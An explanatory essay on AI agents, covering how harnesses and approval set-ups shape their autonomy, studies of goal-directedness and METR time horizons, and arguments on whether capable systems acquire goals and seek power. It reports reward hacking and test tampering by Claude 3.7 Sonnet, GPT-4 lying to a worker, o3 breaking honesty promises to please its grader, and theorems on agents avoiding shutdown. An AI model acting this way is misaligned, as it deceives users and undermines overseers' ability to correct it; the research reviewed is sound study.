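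Sub-agents are further loops that an agent starts through its harness. The main agent might write instructions for five of them, each of which sorts one folder of mail and returns a summary. This saves time and keeps the main agent's context short. But the main agent then works from the five summaries instead of the mail, and its user may see only a summary of those. Each time the main agent writes instructions, it may also leave out a condition that the user mentioned only once.

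Several agents running at once already produce more work than one person could follow step by step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day in October 2026. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

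### One model in four set-ups

The effect of these choices is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Suppose a mailbox receives 60 messages a day, and the assistant makes one decision about each: keep it, archive it or reply. The owner could use the assistant in four ways.

| Set-up | What it can change | Decisions between human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing in the mailbox, only what the owner reads | None takes effect until the owner acts on it |
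| Drafts for approval | The drafts folder | One, if the owner reads each draft before sending it |
| Acts with approval | Any message in the mailbox, and whatever its replies set in motion | One if the owner approves each action, or 60 if the owner approves a day's list with one click |
| Acts alone on a schedule | The same, plus its own notes for later runs | 420, if the owner reviews the results once a week |

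The third row covers a wide range of human approval. An owner might approve the archiving of 60 newsletters a day one at a time, or check a single list and click "approve all", and the software can record either as human approval.

Suppose that in each set-up the model mistakes a supplier's bill for an advertisement on Monday. In the answers-only set-up, the owner sees the bill in a list of messages to archive and can leave it where it is. An owner who approves each action can also catch the mistake. In the scheduled set-up, the assistant archives the bill and may add a note that this supplier sends advertisements, which could lead it to archive any reminders the supplier sends that week.

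### Where the goal comes from

An agent's goal can come from several sources. The user's instruction sets the immediate task. The system prompt, a standing text that the developer places in the context before the user's request, sets general aims and limits. Training also leaves the model with tendencies, such as being polite or keeping answers short, that operate even when neither text mentions them. For example, a user might ask a mail assistant to clear out everything old, while the system prompt requires it to keep all mail from the legal department. If training has also given the model a habit of finishing quickly, it may archive by date without checking the senders, and so fail to follow the system prompt.

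Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. The agents they describe work out how to reach a goal, but a human provides the initial task, clarifies it and authorises actions that need approval. Autonomy in means can still include forming smaller goals along the way. In the locked folder example, the user asked for archiving, and unlocking the folder would be a goal the model formed itself.

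A model can also receive a clear goal and put only part of its ability to work on it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure how much. They estimate the model's abilities first and then calculate

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

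Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block with a command, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and its abilities would allow 17. The model has then gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.75.

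To find out what each model's abilities would allow, the researchers had it do only the measuring task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it built as well as its measurements allowed.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The researchers found that the longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop.

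Prompts made some difference. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version and "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" in another. The encouragement improved its towers and the discouragement made them worse, but even the encouraged model performed far below its abilities. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Both results suggest that effort is partly a trait that comes from training, and that prompts can only partly change it.

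The scores are out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before. The study also measured only how the models pursued the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short or to finish promptly, which would discourage them from taking a tenth measurement. A low score could therefore reflect a competing tendency rather than a general lack of drive.

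A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach an intermediate goal first. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. If such cues also affect agents doing office work, a stray "to do" list in an old email could distract a mail assistant from its user's request. The study also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for traces of the goal before and after the model reasoned about its task.

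### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of what such systems can do without help is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write this curve is

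p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance at four hours and a 20% chance at sixteen.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By March 2026 it had reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, but growth had sped up. In a January 2026 post on the measure's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) noted a roughly sixfold increase in nine months, or one doubling about every three and a half months.

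In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that the results showed some abilities still improving exponentially.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

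The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

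A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, in the hours they would take a person. METR explicitly says that it is not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may need only a few hours to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours. An agent on a schedule can also run for months on tasks that would each take a person two minutes.

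The measure leaves out much of what matters in ordinary work. A 50% success rate is too low for a job such as paying invoices. Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On those that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to the January post by an author from METR, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. According to the same post, METR had no tasks requiring repeated exchanges with a person, although most projects that last months depend on them.

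Evidence from real workplaces is less favorable, though it also shows rapid improvement. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Performance also varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, which means running trained models.

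Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its internal work. Naam derived the projected horizons from Epoch AI's index, not from METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a well-specified test with an automatic score is easier than most office work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

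### What training fixes and what deployment sets

By the time a company deploys a model, training has fixed its knowledge, its skill at choosing commands and recovering from errors, and its readiness to follow instructions. It has also fixed dispositions that no prompt fully overrides, such as a tendency to stop after one measurement. To change these, a company has to train the model further or choose another.

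Nearly everything else in the loop depends on how the system is deployed. The developer of a product writes the system prompt, connects the tools, and decides whether there is a memory, a timer or a way to start sub-agents. The user provides the task and, in many products, chooses which actions need approval. These decisions determine what the system can change and how many of its choices take effect before anyone reviews them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system in the company's research programme that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people set priorities and decide whether to deploy new models.

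The division between model and harness supports the design-dependence claim for a model on its own, because no amount of training lets a model archive a message without a harness. It is less reassuring about models that other people can use, because the loop fits in a dozen lines and anyone with access to a capable model can write it. Even if a developer trains a model to complete long tasks but sells it only as a chatbot, customers who can run the model from their own software can build an agent with it.

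Measured ability also depends on both the model and the harness. Before testing a model, METR chooses a harness that suits it and adjusts the harness to remove avoidable failures. A published time horizon therefore measures a model in a particular harness, and the same model could do worse in a poor harness or better in a later one.

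## Whether general ability brings goals with it

A mail assistant gets its immediate task from its user. According to two versions of the inevitability claim, a sufficiently capable system would also have goals that nobody gave it. The conceptual version is that general intelligence includes having goals of one's own, and the technical version is that the training that makes a system capable also gives it goals.

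### What "general" has to mean

Micah Lott, who teaches philosophy at Boston College, and William Hasselberger, of the Catholic University of Portugal, defend the conceptual version in *Why AGI could not be just a tool*. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence means intelligence as general as a human's.
2. Anything with such intelligence could lead its own life, with its own purposes and an ordered hierarchy of goals.
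3. Anything that could do this is more than a tool.

Lott and Hasselberger conclude that real AGI would not be merely the useful tool that some people hope to build, because a mere tool would lack capacities essential to human intelligence.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. One reason to accept it is that ordinary tasks often require a sense of what matters. A person clearing an inbox has to decide whether to stop and deal with a message from a hospital, which depends on priorities unrelated to email. A system that could not weigh goals from different parts of life would be less general than a person.

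A system can know someone's priorities without sharing them. A secretary may know that an employer puts a daughter's school play above any client, and schedule meetings around the play without caring about it. A general-purpose AI system might work out which goals matter most to its user in the same way, yet have no goals of its own.

"General" also has a weaker meaning. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model's generality depends on the range of tasks it can perform competently. By that standard, a system that answered every question as well as the best specialist, but did nothing between questions, would be extremely general. Lott and Hasselberger would have to say that it lacked human-level general intelligence. They can define the term that way, but then their conclusion applies only to systems that could lead their own lives, and companies that want a wide range of competence may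 never build one. Even a system that could lead its own life might not do so much of the time, just as many people spend most of the working day on an employer's purposes.

### Where new desires come from

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that intelligence and agency are distinct. It defines intelligence as the ability to change the world in line with one's desires, and a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. Neither definition requires consciousness. The article calls desires "productive" if they can guide behaviour in many more situations than others can. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that salad is nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad.

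AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, has a desire that leads to a very narrow range of behavior. It is disposed to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it. AlphaZero is therefore not a general agent, despite its superhuman intelligence at one thing. General agency doesn't require exceptional intelligence either, since cats have it.

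The article argues that AlphaZero could not become a general agent by getting better at chess. An agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, as when someone looks out of the window to check whether it is raining, but looking does not make anyone want rain. New desires have to come from existing desires or from an outside influence, and the desire to win on a digital board only produces narrower ones, such as the desire to move a certain pawn.

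This is a good argument against the idea that a specialised program might suddenly acquire general aims, but a weaker one against the technical version of the inevitability claim. The article accepts that a programmer or natural selection can give an agent new desires, and reinforcement learning is a similar outside influence. Users also give general-purpose systems very productive goals, such as "look after my mail". The article says researchers are unlikely to build a general agent by accident, but gives no argument for this.

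### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can simply answer questions when acting does not help. When acting does help, the agent can do better. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept all this and still think the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent.

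Gwern argues that the agent would be more intelligent because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a supplier changed its address at some point in a series of 1,000 messages, and a program has to find the first message with the new address. If the program can choose which messages to open, it can start with the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. It will need to open about ten. If it receives the messages in random order, it will usually need hundreds. Gwern's real examples include trials that stop once the results are clear, often after a fraction of the observations a fixed-size trial would need, and attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input.

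Gwern is right that such choices make learning more efficient, but they can be very limited actions. Attention is a standard part of large language models and changes nothing outside the network. The program that searches the 1,000 messages finishes after opening about ten, and it doesn't need access to anything besides the messages. Developers could let a system choose its data and computing time from a range they fix in advance, much as Karnofsky proposed for tools.

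Chai and Railton argue from natural history. Even the earliest organisms had to solve problems to survive, and by acting they found out where their expectations were wrong. This improved their problem-solving, which allowed more complex action. Chai and Railton find the same pattern in AlphaZero, which improved as its developers removed human-designed input and let it learn from its own games. They expect agency to become increasingly central to AI research.

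They also suggest why an agent's goals might change. The more its behaviour is wired in, the less it can adapt to changing circumstances, and living agents revise even their ultimate goals. AlphaZero does not support this point, because it learned from an enormous amount of its own experience but still had the goal its developers gave it.

Language models also show that a system can benefit from other people's agency without acting itself, because they learn from what people have written about their own actions. Taking actions clearly helps AI systems learn, but this does not mean they need goals outside the tasks they learn from.

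### Whether a tool would recommend becoming an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the user's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. If a user wants a tidy inbox for as little effort as possible, for example, letting the program archive messages every night will probably work better than any plan that requires daily approval. The plan might also be less direct, such as having people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

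One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Someone replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

The reply is correct, but a person then has to carry out the plan. Developers could also have the tool reject plans that expand its own permissions, though a complicated plan might do so in a way they had not anticipated. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is misleading, because a program can find such a plan by scoring options, without preferring to be an agent. Armstrong adds that the tool might conceal this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. This more alarming version of the argument therefore assumes that the tool already has preferences about what its user does.

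### Long tasks and persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute that Karnofsky criticised. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. Engineers grow AI systems through training instead of crafting each part, and the resulting systems often do things nobody asked for.

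Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic reported that it mostly cheated by returning the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, but that it also altered some of the tests. Users reported that it hid the cheating in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this behavior to training methods that reward a model for cheating whenever it isn't caught. They also cite GPT-4, which told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out software.

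These cases are good evidence that developers do not fully choose a model's dispositions, but weaker evidence that models have goals of their own, because each trick served the task the model was working on.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that longer tasks require more initiative. A project that takes months will run into obstacles nobody foresaw. A system that changed its aim at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same aim. It then behaves as if it wants something, whatever is happening inside it. A strong chess program already does this on a small scale, steering the game towards checkmate no matter how its opponent plays.

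On this view, an AI system's aim may also differ from the one its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them desires for food, warmth and the admiration of friends. People later invented contraception, which serves many of those desires but prevents the reproduction they evolved to promote. Training might similarly leave an AI system with aims that happened to go along with high scores.

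The point about persistence is hard to dispute, and the rapid growth in METR's time horizons would be hard to explain without some increase in persistence. But a system only needs to keep an aim until the task ends, and the harness can help by including the user's instruction in the model's input on every pass. Given a different instruction, the system would pursue a different aim just as persistently. Whether training also leaves unintended aims in the model is an empirical question.

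### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that is easy to mistake for a proof of the inevitability claim. The result applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a certain probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. An agent given a goal with up to n steps reaches it at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

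Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can recover a world model from those choices. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5. If a perfect agent can handle goals with 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. With 5,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.01. An agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one must handle 101 steps to bring the maximum error down to 0.1. A system therefore cannot be good at long tasks in general without having learned a lot about how its environment works.

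The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a supplier answers each message with some unknown probability. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the supplier answers at most 40 of its next 100 messages, or the supplier answers more than 40. The agent must commit to one with its first action, and a competent agent will choose the more likely one. The researcher then raises the number from 40 until the agent's choice changes. If it changes at about 60, the agent's behaviour implies a probability of about 0.6.

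In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception to the theorem, because they need no world model. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information.

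The theorem shows that a capable agent must have a world model, but it does not follow that a system with a good world model must be an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates agents' working environments, and that developers can either keep separate from an agent or combine with one. Such a simulator might predict that a mail program will return an error for a locked folder, but it has no goal of archiving anything.

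The step from a world model to an agent may still be short. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal. A developer would only need to add a goal and a procedure for finding plans. People can decide whether to add these, but they cannot rely on technical difficulty as a safeguard.

Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes a history and a goal as input and returns an action. This definition also helps to separate generality from having goals of one's own. The agent is general because it can pursue whichever goal it receives, but the definition doesn't specify any action for it to take without one.

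### Consistent preferences

Another argument starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an assistant that books meeting rooms prefers room A to room B, room B to room C, and room C to room A, and will pay a dollar each time to switch to a room it prefers. It starts with A and pays a dollar for C, another for B and a third to get back to A. It now has the room it started with and three dollars less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

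A famous theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern describes agents with consistent preferences. One of its conditions, transitivity, rules out preferences that go in a circle. Another, completeness, requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Two more conditions concern gambles. If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function U such that it always prefers the option with the highest expected utility:

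expected utility = Σ p(outcome) × U(outcome)

According to the coherence argument, training penalises waste, so capable systems will stop making exploitable choices and will end up maximising expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) objects that an agent can avoid exploitation without meeting all the conditions, in particular completeness. Suppose an assistant has no preference between a fast way of sorting mail and a careful way, even if the fast way costs an extra dollar. It isn't exactly indifferent between the two, because then the extra dollar would make it prefer the careful way. It might swap the fast way for the careful way, then swap back at the higher price, and so lose a dollar. It can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Its preferences are still incomplete, so it has no utility function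 of the kind in the theorem, but nobody can exploit it in this way. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, also rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility.

The conclusion would also imply less than it seems to. Richens and colleagues note that one can assign a utility function and a world model even to a system that acts completely at random. A utility function could assign value only to carrying out the latest instruction, and a system that maximised it would be obedient. Training that removes inconsistencies would make a system pursue its goals more efficiently, but would not determine what those goals were or how long they lasted.

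### Reward-seeking in o3

Training might give a model the goal of getting a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this goal in OpenAI's o3 model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score well without doing this. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intentions behave the same way.

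To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They wrote fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of programming and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the two preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader, their behaviour would differ, and the size of the difference would measure how much the grader's supposed preference mattered. The documents described what each authority liked but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no examples to copy.

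In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about only one authority, and the results were ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law preferred a certain style. It inferred that the leadership agreed with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers solved this by setting two authorities against each other. They then tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified that authority every time on short programming tasks.

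They applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and had to break its promise to complete a task. The documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while the leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. These were the rates at which the model broke its promise:

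| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Results for programming style, averaged over 14 evaluations, showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over other authorities, while its choices among the other authorities changed relatively little. The models sometimes stated this motive in their reasoning. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers and decided to satisfy the grader.

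This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a goal its developers did not intend. But the tests covered only coding environments, where models often see clues about how a program will grade their work, and the effect varied between evaluations. The 87% figure was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the change came mainly from a fall in cheating when the model believed that honesty would be rewarded. Some models also recognised the test, and one said it would choose what users wanted because graders would reward that.

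### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Under reinforcement learning, a behaviour that earns high scores can spread through a model somewhat as a gene spreads through a population. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the kind that biologists use for natural selection. In simplified form,

odds after t batches = odds at the start × e^(κηgt)

Here a batch is one round of attempts and updates, and g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's scores lie above those of the alternatives. The constant κη depends on the training method. If κηg is 0.01 and the model shows a behaviour in 1% of attempts at the start, it will show it in about half after 460 batches. The Beam researchers fitted the constant on one run, then compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79. They also used measurements taken before reinforcement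 learning to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would spread or die out.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

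A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model uses a trick that works in only one environment in 10% of attempts, and works out what the grader rewards in 0.1%. Each batch in which a strategy helps multiplies its weight by e^0.01. If all 1,000 batches come from that one environment, both weights grow by the same factor, and the trick remains 100 times as common. If the batches come equally from ten environments, the trick helps in only 100 of them, so its weight grows by a factor of e^1. Working out what the grader rewards helps in all 1,000, so its weight grows by a factor of e^10, which makes it about 81 times as common as the trick.

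*Physics of RL* had earlier proposed the same hypothesis using a toy model, in which a greater variety of training environments could make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that the argument holds only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. If learning to satisfy the grader of a coding task did not change a model's behaviour on a mail task, variety would give reward-seeking no advantage.

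Doing what the user intends is also a strategy that works in many environments. If graders always rewarded it, variety in the environments would favour it as much as reward-seeking. It falls behind when graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeking model can exploit them, and even a small advantage compounds. An advantage of 0.001 per batch multiplies the ratio between the two strategies by about 148 over 5,000 batches.

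Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to show how reinforcement learning can amplify strategies that are already common, so developers may be able to influence the outcome before reinforcement learning begins. They can also change what they reward. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. Training may well produce general dispositions whatever developers do, but these results suggest that developers have considerable influence over which ones.

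### Goals within a task and lasting goals

A goal within a task ends when the task does. A mail assistant looking for a missing bill might search three folders and then ask the user for the supplier's name, but it stops pursuing that goal once the task is over. A lasting goal would affect what the assistant did afterwards. For example, it might leave itself notes to make next week's work easier, even though nobody had asked for them.

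Most of the performance arguments concern goals within a task. Choosing data, recovering from errors and planning many steps ahead all help a system complete an assignment, but none of them requires it to care about anything after the assignment ends. The distinction between goals within a task and goals that outlast it is less useful when the assignment is very long. If a company tells an agent to keep the company's suppliers satisfied indefinitely, the task itself includes a lasting goal, which the company chose.

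Reward-seeking can be of either kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that chooses actions to raise its reward in the current training episode, which usually covers one attempt at a task. Such a model might cheat on every test without ever giving up something in one episode to gain something in the next. It would have a lasting disposition, because the same weights produce the same tendency each time, but no plan that extends beyond the episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from those that seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The latter would need a goal that lasts beyond the episode.

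Their test cannot tell these apart, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is monitoring them. To look for a lasting goal, a researcher would have to test whether a model would accept a lower score now in exchange for a later benefit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly similar to an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

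## Whether an agent would seek influence beyond its task

Suppose a company tells its mail assistant to answer every customer within an hour. Extra computing power, access to other accounts and staying switched on would all help it do this, so an agent that plans ahead might pursue them as instrumental goals even though the instruction doesn't mention them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals.

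### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the thesis well known in papers from 2008 and 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the drives that theorists expect capable agents to share: improving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and being economically rational. It describes them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Even an agent that only calculates digits of π would have a reason to acquire more resources and remove potential threats.

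Bostrom argues that some things improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the most obvious example because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, an agent can't complete a task such as fetching coffee if it is dead.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that, if this is right, a highly intelligent system with the goal of making paperclips would use its intelligence to make them, rather than realise that the goal is pointless and take up art.

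The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that have goals and plan how to reach them. How well it applies also depends on how long the goals last, since an assistant whose only goal is to sort today's mail has little use for power next year.

### Carlsmith's argument

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the thesis to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a later version of the argument, which makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

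1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, than misaligned agents that still seem attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
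6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity or its long-term potential.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities. If each were 80%, the product would be about 26%.

Instrumental convergence supports the claims about alignment and power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", so an agent with bad objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power. Developers will find it hard to identify useful goals for which power has no value. But the argument for disempowerment depends on people choosing to build and deploy such agents, not on intelligence alone.

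### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. A small case shows the idea. An agent can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n other outcomes. Suppose its utilities for these outcomes are random, no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, and there are no ties. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Shutdown is the favourite with probability 1/(n + 1), so

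P(agent prefers to stay on) = n / (n + 1)

With one alternative to shutdown, the probability is 50%. With three it is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the world, and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. They prove that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two outcomes, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the reward of 3 in two of the six possible arrangements, and the other four favour staying on. The theorem does not require a particular probability distribution.

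They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s if it always acted in the best way, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which it receives whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate γ. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

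Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules but vary the rewards. For most reward functions, the best strategy is to avoid dying immediately, because death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival gives access to thousands of other situations.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent sees its current state and always makes the best choice. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to extend to more realistic agents but had not proved this. Their shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that values only the next step has no reason to care about the options a choice opens up later.

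The formula also depends on the assumption about ties. If a mail assistant cares only about whether today's mail is sorted, then once it has finished, shutdown is as good as any other outcome, so the formula no longer applies and the assistant has no reason to stay on.

### Why a trained system is not a random draw

Developers do not choose a system's goals at random, and Thorstad argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from how it would behave under most rearrangements of its values. Suppose someone can either help an old woman across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the values were swapped, this person would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but this person would hardly be more likely to commit one.

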